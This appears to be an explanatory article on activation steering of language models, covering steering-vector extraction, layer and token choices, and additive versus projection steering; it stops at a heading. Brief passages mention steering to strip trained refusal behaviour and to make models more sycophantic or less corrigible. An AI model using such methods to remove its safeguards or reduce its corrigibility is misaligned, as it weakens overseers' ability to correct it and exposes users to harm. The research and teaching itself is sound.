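# Activation steering of large language models: how steering vectors work and why users share them

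## What activation steering is

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. A user adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. This shifts the output, for instance towards cheerfulness or away from refusing requests. The model's weights, the billions of values it acquired in training, do not change, so the effect ends when the user stops adding the vector. Vectors are small, typically a few thousand numbers for each layer they act on, and people publish them for others to load. They are called control vectors in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, and in repeng, a Python library for making vectors.

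### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of what happens there. Each layer takes the current list for a token, computes something from it, and adds the result to the list. Part of the layer, called attention, also brings in information from earlier tokens. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model turns this total into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

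An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. The length of this list, called the hidden size, is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. A steering vector must be the same length as the activation it is added to, so a vector made for one of these models will not fit the others.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. This largely explains why activation steering works. Numbers that a person adds at a middle layer carry forward to every later layer, just as if an earlier layer had added them.

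### Directions and cosine similarity

Nobody can picture a space with 4,096 dimensions, so this example uses lists of two numbers, which follow the same rules and can be drawn on graph paper. The list (3, 4) is an arrow that goes three squares across and four up, and its length is 5. The arrow for (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. The similarity between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1 because they point in exactly the same direction. It is 0 between (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and −1 between (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions.

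Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a couple of hundredths of zero, whereas two random arrows on graph paper often point in similar or opposite directions. A cosine of 0.3 between two steering vectors is therefore far larger than chance would produce. But a cosine near 0 is poor evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate, since even random concepts can have a cosine near 0, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

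### The basic operation

The whole intervention fits on one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed for a token at the chosen layer, and v is the steering vector. The strength, α, is a number that multiplies every entry of v before the addition. The result, h', replaces h, and the model continues as usual. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and −2 gives (1, 4). A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait, and a strength of 0 leaves h unchanged.

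*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In one example, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. When the vector is added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a strength of 2, the model calls this a great idea. With a strength of −2, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar and fat.

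Raising α sometimes makes a behaviour steadily more likely, but not always. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change or correct the system, the larger Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 unsteered and 0.83 at +1. For sycophancy, the same model's figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered the score slightly. One limitation of the formula is that it adds the same amount whether the behaviour is absent or already strong, so, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, the strength alone may not determine how the steered model behaves.

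### Steering, prompting and training

Most people who want to change a model's behaviour either prompt it differently or train it further. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as another way to do this and compares the methods. Full fine-tuning continues the training and may alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of values to train by a factor of up to 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

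| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that the model processes | Any chat window or API | Delete the instruction |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all the weights | The weights and heavy training hardware, or a provider that runs the training | Go back to a saved copy of the original weights |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | As for fine-tuning, with much less memory | Unload the adapter; if someone has merged it into the weights, restore a saved copy |
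| Steering | Activations, during the run | The activations at the chosen layer | Stop adding the vector |

Making a vector can take little computation, because the simplest methods only run the model forwards and record its activations. Training also requires working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two GPUs, and computed a vector in under five minutes on one.

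Changing a layer's weights affects the output only by changing the activations the layer produces, so fine-tuning has something in common with steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that small weight changes are approximately equivalent to activation shifts. In its experiments, trained activation shifts came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. A plain steering vector is more limited because it adds the same shift for every input, whereas a weight update can shift activations differently for each one.

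A prompt also acts through the activations, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) acknowledges that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, the blogger Sean Goedecke asks why anyone would steer a model to be wordier when they could simply tell it to be. He added an answer from readers to the post, which is that steering can remove trained behaviour that a prompt won't change, especially the refusal of certain requests.

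### Who can steer a model

Adding anything to h requires access to h. A company that sells access to a model through an API normally returns only text and keeps the activations on its own servers. Goedecke gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which only OpenAI can find or expose steering vectors. Everyone else needs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs a model can read and change anything it computes. DwarfStar 4 prompted Goedecke's post. It is a version of llama.cpp that the developer antirez stripped down to run a single open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it has steering built in.

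The alternative is a provider that gives users access to the activations. Neuronpedia, a website for studying the insides of models, accepts vectors that users upload. For each vector, users specify the model, the layer, the exact point in the layer and a default strength. The example in the documentation is a "dinosaurs" vector for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched a hosted service called Ember that worked with Llama 3.3 70B. The company has deprecated its demo and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Both providers offered open-weight models, which users could also run themselves, so the services mainly saved them the hardware and the setup.

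### How the method developed

Researchers were doing arithmetic on neural networks' internal numbers before large language models existed. In the 2010s, they found that in some systems that represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". Others made generated faces smile by shifting the vectors used to generate them in a particular direction.

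Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to a frozen language model, the smallest GPT-2. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train networks, until adding it made the model produce one chosen sentence. The model reproduced its target sentences almost perfectly when they added the vector at the sixth or seventh of its twelve layers, but mostly failed when they added it at the embedding or just before the output. A vector that produces one sentence is not much use for control, but they then subtracted the average vector for 100 negative restaurant reviews from the average for 100 positive ones, scaled the difference, and added it to the vector for a new sentence. In one example, this changed the description of desserts from "very bland"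 to "very tasty".

The following year, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that needs no optimisation, Activation Addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method runs two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference while the model processes another prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Vectors made this way are noisy, because a single pair of prompts differs in more ways than the intended one.

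In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended this work to reading a model's state as well as controlling it. They collected activations from a set of contrasting texts, usually between 5 and 128, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the largest Llama 2 Chat model picked the right answer 29.9% of the time by the standard method of scoring. Scoring the answers by a truthfulness direction instead raised accuracy to between 65.9% and 69.8%. Zou and colleagues also described an operation that removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, whereas the basic formula only adds to the activation.

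Contrastive activation addition, the method in the dessert example, followed in December 2023. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al., after lead author Panickssery's former name. Earlier work had also used mean differences, but Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of contrastive pairs. Each pair repeats the same multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one question. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt and tested it on chat models that had already gone through safety training, for seven behaviours including refusal and hallucination.

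### The linear representation hypothesis

Activation steering assumes that "more sycophantic" or "more truthful" corresponds to a direction that stays roughly the same from one text to the next. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. People dispute the hypothesis, partly because they mean different things by it. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which says that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, which says that some are.

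The strong version has counterexamples. Researchers at MIT and IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A single direction can't capture this, because moving in a straight line from Monday never leads back to Monday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for models of this type, but accepts that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful.

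Even when a concept has a direction, that direction may overlap with those of other concepts. On a flat sheet of paper, only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so an arrow for a third concept must overlap with at least one of them, and steering along it affects the other concepts too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses this case to show why steering cannot always leave other concepts unchanged. Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for linear directions as overwhelming, but warns that a direction computed from a limited set of examples may also capture other things that happened to vary with the target concept.

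Lee and colleagues see the weak version as defective because one success is enough to confirm it but no failure can refute it. They want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the test data, and an experiment with the board game Othello shows why. Researchers first used classifiers to look for a direction separating black from white pieces inside a small model trained on game records, but accuracy was only 62% to 75%. It reached 99% when they classified the pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead. The model had contained this direction from the start, but the researchers had first tested the wrong contrast. Someone choosing examples for a steering vector can make the same mistake.

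Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering needs only some places in the network where adding a vector has a predictable effect, even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. They think experiments have found enough of these places. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the experiments. Steering tends to work best in the middle layers, while the best-known mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to the last layer, just before the model produces its probabilities, as Lee and colleagues observe.

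## Making a steering vector from contrasting examples

Most steering vectors come from the difference in activations between example texts that show a trait and texts that don't. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the common methods differ mainly in how many examples they use, where they read the activations and whether they transform the differences afterwards. The examples need at least as much care as the calculation, because whatever separates the two sets of texts ends up in the vector, including unintended differences such as length.

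### Choosing the contrast and writing the pairs

Naming a trait also means deciding what to compare it with. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a tutorial on vgel.me by repeng's developer, describes a vector that makes a small open-weight model talk as if on drugs. The positive texts include an instruction to act "high on psychedelic drugs", and the negative ones include an instruction to act "sober from psychedelic drugs". The second phrase is awkward, but "sober" alone would have made the vector partly about alcohol.

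The negative example can be neutral rather than the opposite of the trait. PSYCTL's *Build Steering Dataset*, the guide to a command-line tool for personality steering, pairs an in-character reply with a neutral one. In its sample record, somebody greets Alice at a party. The extroverted reply is "I'm so excited to be here! Want to dance?" and the neutral one is "I'm fine, thanks. Just looking around." A vector made from such pairs points from neutral to extroverted. The examples don't show what an introvert would say, so applying the vector with a negative strength may not make the model sound introverted.

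The two texts in a pair should differ only in the trait. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs per concept that differ in only one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The repeng tutorial puts the contrast in an instruction. One text in each pair has an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other an untruthful person. Both then continue with the same opening of a true statement, such as "The Earth". These openings come from about 300 facts, which the script cuts off at every possible point except near the end, so a fact of twelve tokens yields six pairs.

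For a chat model, the texts then go into the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The model learned to behave as an assistant on text in this format, and without it the model may just be continuing a document when it is recorded. The repeng script places the instruction in the user's turn and the opening of the fact in the assistant's, so the model is partway through its own answer when the script records it. The sample prompts for *cvector-generator*, llama.cpp's tool for making vectors, have the markup typed into the text, so whoever writes the examples needs to know which markup the model expects.

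### Recording the activations

If the texts are already complete, the model only has to process them in a prefill, the pass that normally comes before it generates its first token. During this pass, software stores the activations, usually at every layer, and then computes a separate vector for each layer. In the repeng tutorial, processing the honesty examples took 48 seconds and computing the vectors took another 20.

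A text has one activation per token at each layer, but the calculation needs one per text. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers personality traits, computes three versions: the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the activation at the prompt's last token. By the last token, attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt, and the model is about to start answering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the activation at this token. *Persona Matters* uses the response average in its experiments, which suits traits that show throughout a reply.

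Taking activations from a badly chosen token position can add unwanted information to the steering vector. For example, the chef sentences end in the word that differs, so the last token's activation encodes the word "happy" itself along with whatever the model represents about happiness.

### A worked extraction

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers instead of 4,096, and four texts give these values at the chosen layer and position:

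| | Positive text | Negative text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Average | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |

The steering vector is the average positive activation minus the average negative one, which gives v = (2, 0, 0). Averaging the differences within the two pairs gives the same result. The first number is 2 higher in the positive text of both pairs, so the average difference is 2. The second is 1 in every text, so the difference is 0. The third is lower in the positive text of one pair and higher by the same amount in the other, so the differences cancel out.

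Working pair by pair lets the maker inspect each difference. A pair whose difference points away from all the others probably contains a mistake, and how well the differences agree partly predicts how well the vector will steer. Some recipes also rescale the vector to a length of 1, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* does. Here that would turn (2, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0), and a user would need to double the strength to get the same effect.

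### Ways to compute the direction

The worked example uses the mean difference, which has no settings to tune and needs no training. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) writes it as

u = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(p)

where the first sum runs over the positive texts D₊, the second over the negative texts D₋, and a(p) is the activation for text p. The two sets don't have to form pairs or even be the same size, although pairs make it easier to keep everything else equal.

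Some traits have no obvious opposite. It isn't clear what the negative of a fantasy story would be. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average activation over a broad sample of ordinary text instead. They treat each activation as a sum of three parts:

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction for the behaviour, αᵢ is how strongly text i shows it, b is an offset that all the model's activations share, and vᵢ is whatever else is particular to that text. Averaging over many fantasy stories shrinks the vᵢ term but leaves b, which is large and unrelated to fantasy. The average over ordinary text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves f.

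Jorgensen and colleagues checked which words the vectors pointed towards in GPT-2-XL. Without subtracting the background average, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same five words, among them "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the subtraction, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". On six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the subtraction raised the accuracy of steered GPT-J-6B from 29.2% to 45.7% at the best layer, though it didn't help at every layer. Both models are old, but the algebra is the same for any model. In the worked example, the average of all four activations is (1, 1, 1), and subtracting it from the positive average gives (1, 0, 0), which is half the difference between the positive and negative averages. This holds whenever the background has equal numbers of positive and negative texts.

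Zou and colleagues use the direction along which the differences vary most. This is called the first principal component, and the method of finding it is principal component analysis, or PCA. The repeng tutorial applies PCA to the differences at each layer, only because it seemed to work well. The llama.cpp generator also uses PCA by default, but users can choose the mean instead. PCA makes sense if the trait is the main thing the differences have in common, since smaller inconsistencies then fall into other components.

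PCA can return the wrong direction, though, because the textbook version first subtracts the average difference. In the worked example, the differences are (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1). Measured from zero, they spread out most along the first number, which is the right direction. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1), so the first component becomes (0, 0, 1), the one direction on which the pairs disagree. Reversing the order of subtraction within half of the pairs avoids this problem. A principal component also has no sign, so the software must check which end belongs to the positive texts. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared mean differences with PCA and with directions from trained classifiers, on multiple-choice questions and open-ended text. Both their experiments and their theory favour the mean difference.

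The remaining option is gradient descent, which Subramani and colleagues used to find vectors that produce one chosen sentence. For a trait, the vector is instead trained to make the wanted responses more probable across many examples. The same examples can often be used for both approaches. PSYCTL's datasets, for instance, work for mean differences and for BiPO, an optimisation method that learns from preferred and rejected replies. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), BiPO and similar methods can give strong control, but they are more complicated to train, have more settings to tune and produce vectors that are harder to interpret.

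### Are mean differences natural or just weaker?

Even if optimised vectors steer better, one possible reason to keep averaging, besides convenience, is that a mean difference is more natural. It comes from activations that the model produced while processing text, whereas gradient descent can find any vector that scores well, including ones that no text would produce. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Africa uses naturalness as part of an explanation for why mean differences should work. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, sees some merit in the intuition but disagrees with the conclusion, arguing that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that optimised vectors steer better while keeping the quality of the text.

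Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the strength. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Neither result should be possible if a direction stands for one concept, a greater strength means more of that concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

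However, all of these counterexamples are optimised vectors. They show that a model can respond to a direction in strange ways, but not whether it ever responds this way to mean differences. Someone who believes in naturalness could reply that they meant this distinction between optimised vectors and mean differences. Hewitt anticipates the reply and asks for a definition of "natural" that would exclude the counterexamples, while accepting that one may exist.

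Good steering also doesn't prove that the model itself uses the vector's direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added components at right angles to steering vectors, and the altered vectors worked about as well across several models and traits. Many different directions can therefore have nearly the same effect. Until somebody supplies Hewitt's definition, the better arguments for the mean difference are practical, since it takes little compute and anyone with the model and the examples can reproduce it.

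### When pairs differ in more than the trait

Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that points the same way in every pair. Suppose the second number in the worked example rises with the length of a text, and every positive text is longer. The positive activations might become (3, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which makes the vector (2, 2, 0). Its cosine similarity with the intended direction is only 0.71, and adding a thousand more pairs with the same flaw would not improve it. Such flaws are easy to introduce by accident as well as by tampering. For example, Alice's extroverted reply has nine words and an exclamation mark, while her neutral reply has six words and no exclamation mark.

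A steering vector can also pick up the topic of its examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) made vectors for ten concepts from two example sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. With mean-centring, the skewed set lowered the score on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so it mostly represented the topic. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing each example's topic. The paper's own method scored 0.543 without topic labels, by filtering out variation that the concept labels don't account for. Mean-centring is especially prone to picking up the topic because it doesn't use matched negative examples on the same topic, which would cancel it out.

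Sometimes the unwanted difference between the examples is in their answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks at models that decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. A vector for better reasoning might contrast the questions a model got right with those it got wrong. But if the wrong answers fall mostly on one kind of question, the subtraction mainly captures the difference between the labels "entailment" and "contradiction", and adding the vector pushes the model towards a label. Using PCA did not fix this, and accuracy on the original entailment questions fell to 44.2%. The paper's remedies include balancing right and wrong answers within each label before subtracting, and swapping the labels in the template so that they no longer match the logic.

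Even the format of a prompt has unpredictable effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors using seven types of prompt. All seven steered in the right direction on average, and none was clearly the best, but their effects varied widely between inputs and were often the opposite of what was intended.

### AutoLexSteer

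Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) at the University of Melbourne focus on how to construct the pairs. *AutoLexSteer* lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as accidental differences between positive and negative texts. Their system steers a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each text asks the model to guess a word from clues. The clues might be money, finance, teller and account for "bank", and money, finance, bonds and reserve for "treasury". The shared clues keep both texts in the same subject area, and the others provide the contrast.

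GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters then cut them to about 130. The first uses fixed rules to drop lists that contain the answer, a close synonym or an empty word such as "thing", as well as pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. GPT-4o then checks the remainder for problems such as shared clues that don't fit both words. The third filter runs a simple classifier on the activations of the model to be steered. If the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of list, the mean difference between their activations is unlikely to contain the concept, so the system discards them. The last filter merges near-duplicates, which would otherwise make the dataset look larger than it is.

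On Llama-3.1-8B, a GPT-4o judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2, where 1 means a partial shift. The average was 1.28 when the sentence already suggested the target word and 0.66 when it suggested the word to be replaced, which is the harder case. It was 0.18 on sentences about something else, so the vectors were selective. Wang and colleagues also made five vectors toward "bank", each from a different related word. Vectors to the same target from different starting words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so changing the negative side of the contrast changed the direction a good deal even when the positive side stayed the same. Averaging the five vectors raised the first two averages to 1.46 and 0.79.

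They then applied the method to behaviour and compared it with contrastive activation addition, which takes its pairs from multiple-choice questions. The score for refusing harmful requests rose from 0.46 without steering to 1.66 with the new method and 1.36 with the older one. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the new method scored 0.28 and the older one 0.58. The results for honesty, as opposed to sycophancy, followed the same pattern. This is encouraging, but the two methods differ in format, filtering and the number of vectors they average, so we can't tell which of these differences helped. GPT-4o also judged the answers, having written the clues and the harmless test requests. Wang and colleagues call the results for behaviour preliminary. People still had to choose the starting words, and one filter had to be partly switched off because it rejected good clues such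 as "truthful" for "honest".

### How many pairs recipes use

Published recipes range from one pair to thousands of texts.

| Recipe | What the examples contrast | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | Two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" | 1 pair |
| Representation Engineering | Texts with and without a concept | Usually 5 to 128 |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | One prompt with a behaviour expressed or suppressed | About 50 pairs per behaviour |
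| *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* | Sentences that differ in one word | 100 pairs per concept |
| Wang and colleagues | Lists of clues for two words | About 130 pairs per pair of words, after filtering |
| Contrastive activation addition | Two answers to a multiple-choice question | Hundreds of pairs |
| vgel.me | Two instructions followed by the same text | About 300 facts, with several pairs from each |

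The counts are not really comparable. In the repeng tutorial, every honesty pair repeats the same two instructions, and many pairs differ from the next by one token, so thousands of them contain less variety than their number suggests. Any peculiarity of the words "honest" and "untruthful" also appears in every pair. A few dozen pairs with varied subjects and wording may be more useful. For a first attempt, 50 to a few hundred varied pairs is in line with common practice, but none of these papers establishes a minimum that holds for every trait.

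### From a trait's name to a vector

Writing varied pairs by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have another language model write them. The best-known procedure comes from Anthropic's 2025 work (Chen et al.) on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The user supplies only a trait's name and a short description. A capable model then writes pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model also writes questions likely to bring out the trait and a rubric for scoring it.

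*Neural Transparency* (2025) reused the procedure on a small Llama model, with five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions from Claude Haiku. The model answered every question under all ten prompts, giving 400 responses, and a judge scored each one for the trait. *Neural Transparency* kept responses to encouraging prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to discouraging prompts only if they scored below 50. The persona vector is the average activation over the kept responses to encouraging prompts minus the average over the kept responses to discouraging prompts. *Persona Matters* also requires responses to be coherent.

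The filter matters because a model told to be, say, poetic may not be, and failed attempts would dilute the average. A cut-off at 50 is lenient, however, since a positive response that scores 51 and a negative one that scores 49 both pass even though they barely differ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the procedure to 240 traits and kept only those for which at least ten pairs scored 50 or more points apart. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) guards against the topic problem with questions about ethics, technical explanation, everyday advice and other subjects, so that no single subject dominates the activations.

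Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) had several models write them and tested all the resulting vectors on Llama 3 8B. Prompts from larger models gave slightly better results, and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the top score, 9.60 on a personality benchmark.

This procedure gives less control over the examples than writing each pair by hand. If a model gives longer answers whenever it is playful, the playfulness vector will include length, and a judge that scores only playfulness will not prevent this. Short artificial examples can work better. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), researchers at UC San Diego studied how GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model that tended to repeat itself in loops while doing mathematics. Astra had inspected real examples of the problem, but it built its direction from short synthetic texts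 with and without repetition, which the researchers found substantially more effective than Qwen's own output. Repetition is easy to imitate in a few lines, which may not be true of a trait like sycophancy.

### Vectors from a few concept words

Subtracting one word's embedding from another's is an even easier way to make a vector, since it needs no examples, but it worked poorly when Wang and colleagues tried it as a baseline. On sentences that already suggested the target word, it scored 0.43, compared with 1.28 for their own vectors, and it made the text much less fluent than theirs did. Embeddings represent words before the model has processed any context, which is presumably why they do so poorly in the middle layers.

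A newer idea starts from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique for reading activations that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including ones that never appear in its output. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens goes from activations to words. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (September 2026), Makwana tried running it in reverse, starting with a couple of words related to a behaviour and working back to a direction that could be added to the activations.

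Makwana used Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, for which Neuronpedia had already published a lens. An existing vector that makes the model answer in capital letters served as a comparison. Its makers had derived it from a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer that way, which takes more resources. The word-based method also worked very well for capitals, and for making the model speak in a strange manner. It was brittle for more complex behaviours that are hard to express clearly in a few words, and the steered model was prone to hallucination.

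## Applying the vector while the model runs

A user who loads a steering vector has to choose which layers and tokens to steer, and how strongly. The same vector can have no visible effect at one setting and ruin the text at another. Some programs rescale the activation's existing component in the vector's direction instead of adding the vector.

### Which layers to steer

People steer either one layer or many at once. To choose a single layer, they usually try several near the middle of the model and keep the one that steers best on test prompts. The example published with repeng steers 13 of the 32 layers in Mistral 7B, each with its own vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) steers every layer.

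Steering at many layers requires a lower strength, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. For example, adding (2, 0, 0) at ten layers with a strength of 0.5 changes the activation by (10, 0, 0) in total if no layer removes any of it, as much as a single addition with a strength of 5. A strength that suits one layer may also be wrong for another, because activations differ in length from layer to layer. An addition of length 5 changes an activation of length 10 much more, relative to its size, than an activation of length 100.

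Steering can also be applied at different points within a layer. After attention, each layer has a feed-forward network (FFN, also called an MLP), which processes every token separately. DwarfStar 4 (DS4) can steer the output of either part before the model adds it to the residual stream. DS4's guide to this feature, *Directional Steering*, recommends starting with the FFN because its output comes late enough in the layer to represent behaviour, style and topic. Steering the attention output can be more fragile.

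### Which tokens to steer

A steering vector can be added while the model processes the prompt (the prefill), while it generates its answer, or both. Turner and colleagues added it only during the prefill. The generated tokens attend to the altered prompt activations, so the effect carries over into the answer, but it may fade in a long answer because the vector isn't added again. Contrastive activation addition adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. Hsu and colleagues add it at every token, including those in the prompt.

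A model predicts the first word of its answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, so software that starts steering at the first generated token doesn't affect that word. The first word matters for refusal because an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" rarely goes on to help. In a chat model, the prompt ends with the template markup that opens the assistant's turn, and steering from that markup onwards also affects the first word.

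Programs usually keep the results of earlier processing in memory so that they don't have to repeat it. If the user changes the vector's strength halfway through a conversation, these stored results still reflect the old strength. For a clean comparison, the program has to process the conversation again from the start.

Steering can be limited to part of a model's output. DwarfStar 4 (DS4) can wait until the model has finished thinking before it applies the vector. It can also turn steering off during tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, where a push towards chattiness could break the format. A proposed addition to DS4 would gradually change the steering strength to a final value, zero by default, after a set number of generated tokens. This would suit a vector that only needs to influence how an answer begins.

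### Adding or projecting

The basic operation, h' = h + αv, is an addition. DwarfStar 4 uses projection instead:

y' = y − s·d(d·y)

Here y is the list of numbers to be steered, d is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and s is the strength. Multiplying the matching numbers in d and y and adding the results gives d·y, the amount of y that lies along d.

This example uses the activation h = (0.5, 2, 1), the vector v = (2, 0, 0) from the worked extraction, and its rescaled version d = (1, 0, 0). Adding v to h with a strength of 1.5 gives (3.5, 2, 1). Projection with s = 1 subtracts the 0.5 that lies along d, giving (0, 2, 1). With s = −1, it adds another 0.5, giving (1, 2, 1). The table repeats these calculations for h and two other activations that differ from it only in the first number.

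| Activation | Addition, α = 1.5 | Projection, s = 1 | Projection, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2, 1) | (3.5, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| (4, 2, 1) | (7, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 1) |
| (−0.5, 2, 1) | (2.5, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |

Addition raises the first number by 3 in every row. Projection changes it in proportion to its original value, so s = 1 brings it to zero in every row. Projection is therefore well suited to removing a trait, since a strength of 1 removes exactly the amount present. It is less suited to creating one, because doubling zero gives zero, and doubling a negative amount, as in the last row, moves the activation further from the trait.

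However, a value of zero along d may not mean the trait is absent. Activations share a large offset, the b in Jorgensen and colleagues' formula, and part of it may lie along d. If it does, projection also removes that part from the activations for every text.

The sign of the strength is easy to get wrong. When a program adds the vector, a positive strength brings out the trait, but in DwarfStar 4 (DS4) a positive strength suppresses it. If the user loads a vector file without choosing a strength, DS4 applies a strength of 1 to the FFN outputs. DS4's example vector is the average activation for terse prompts minus the average for detailed ones, calculated from 100 pairs, so a strength of −1 makes answers shorter. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 67 words at −1, 136 at 0 and 140 at 1.

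### Setting the strength

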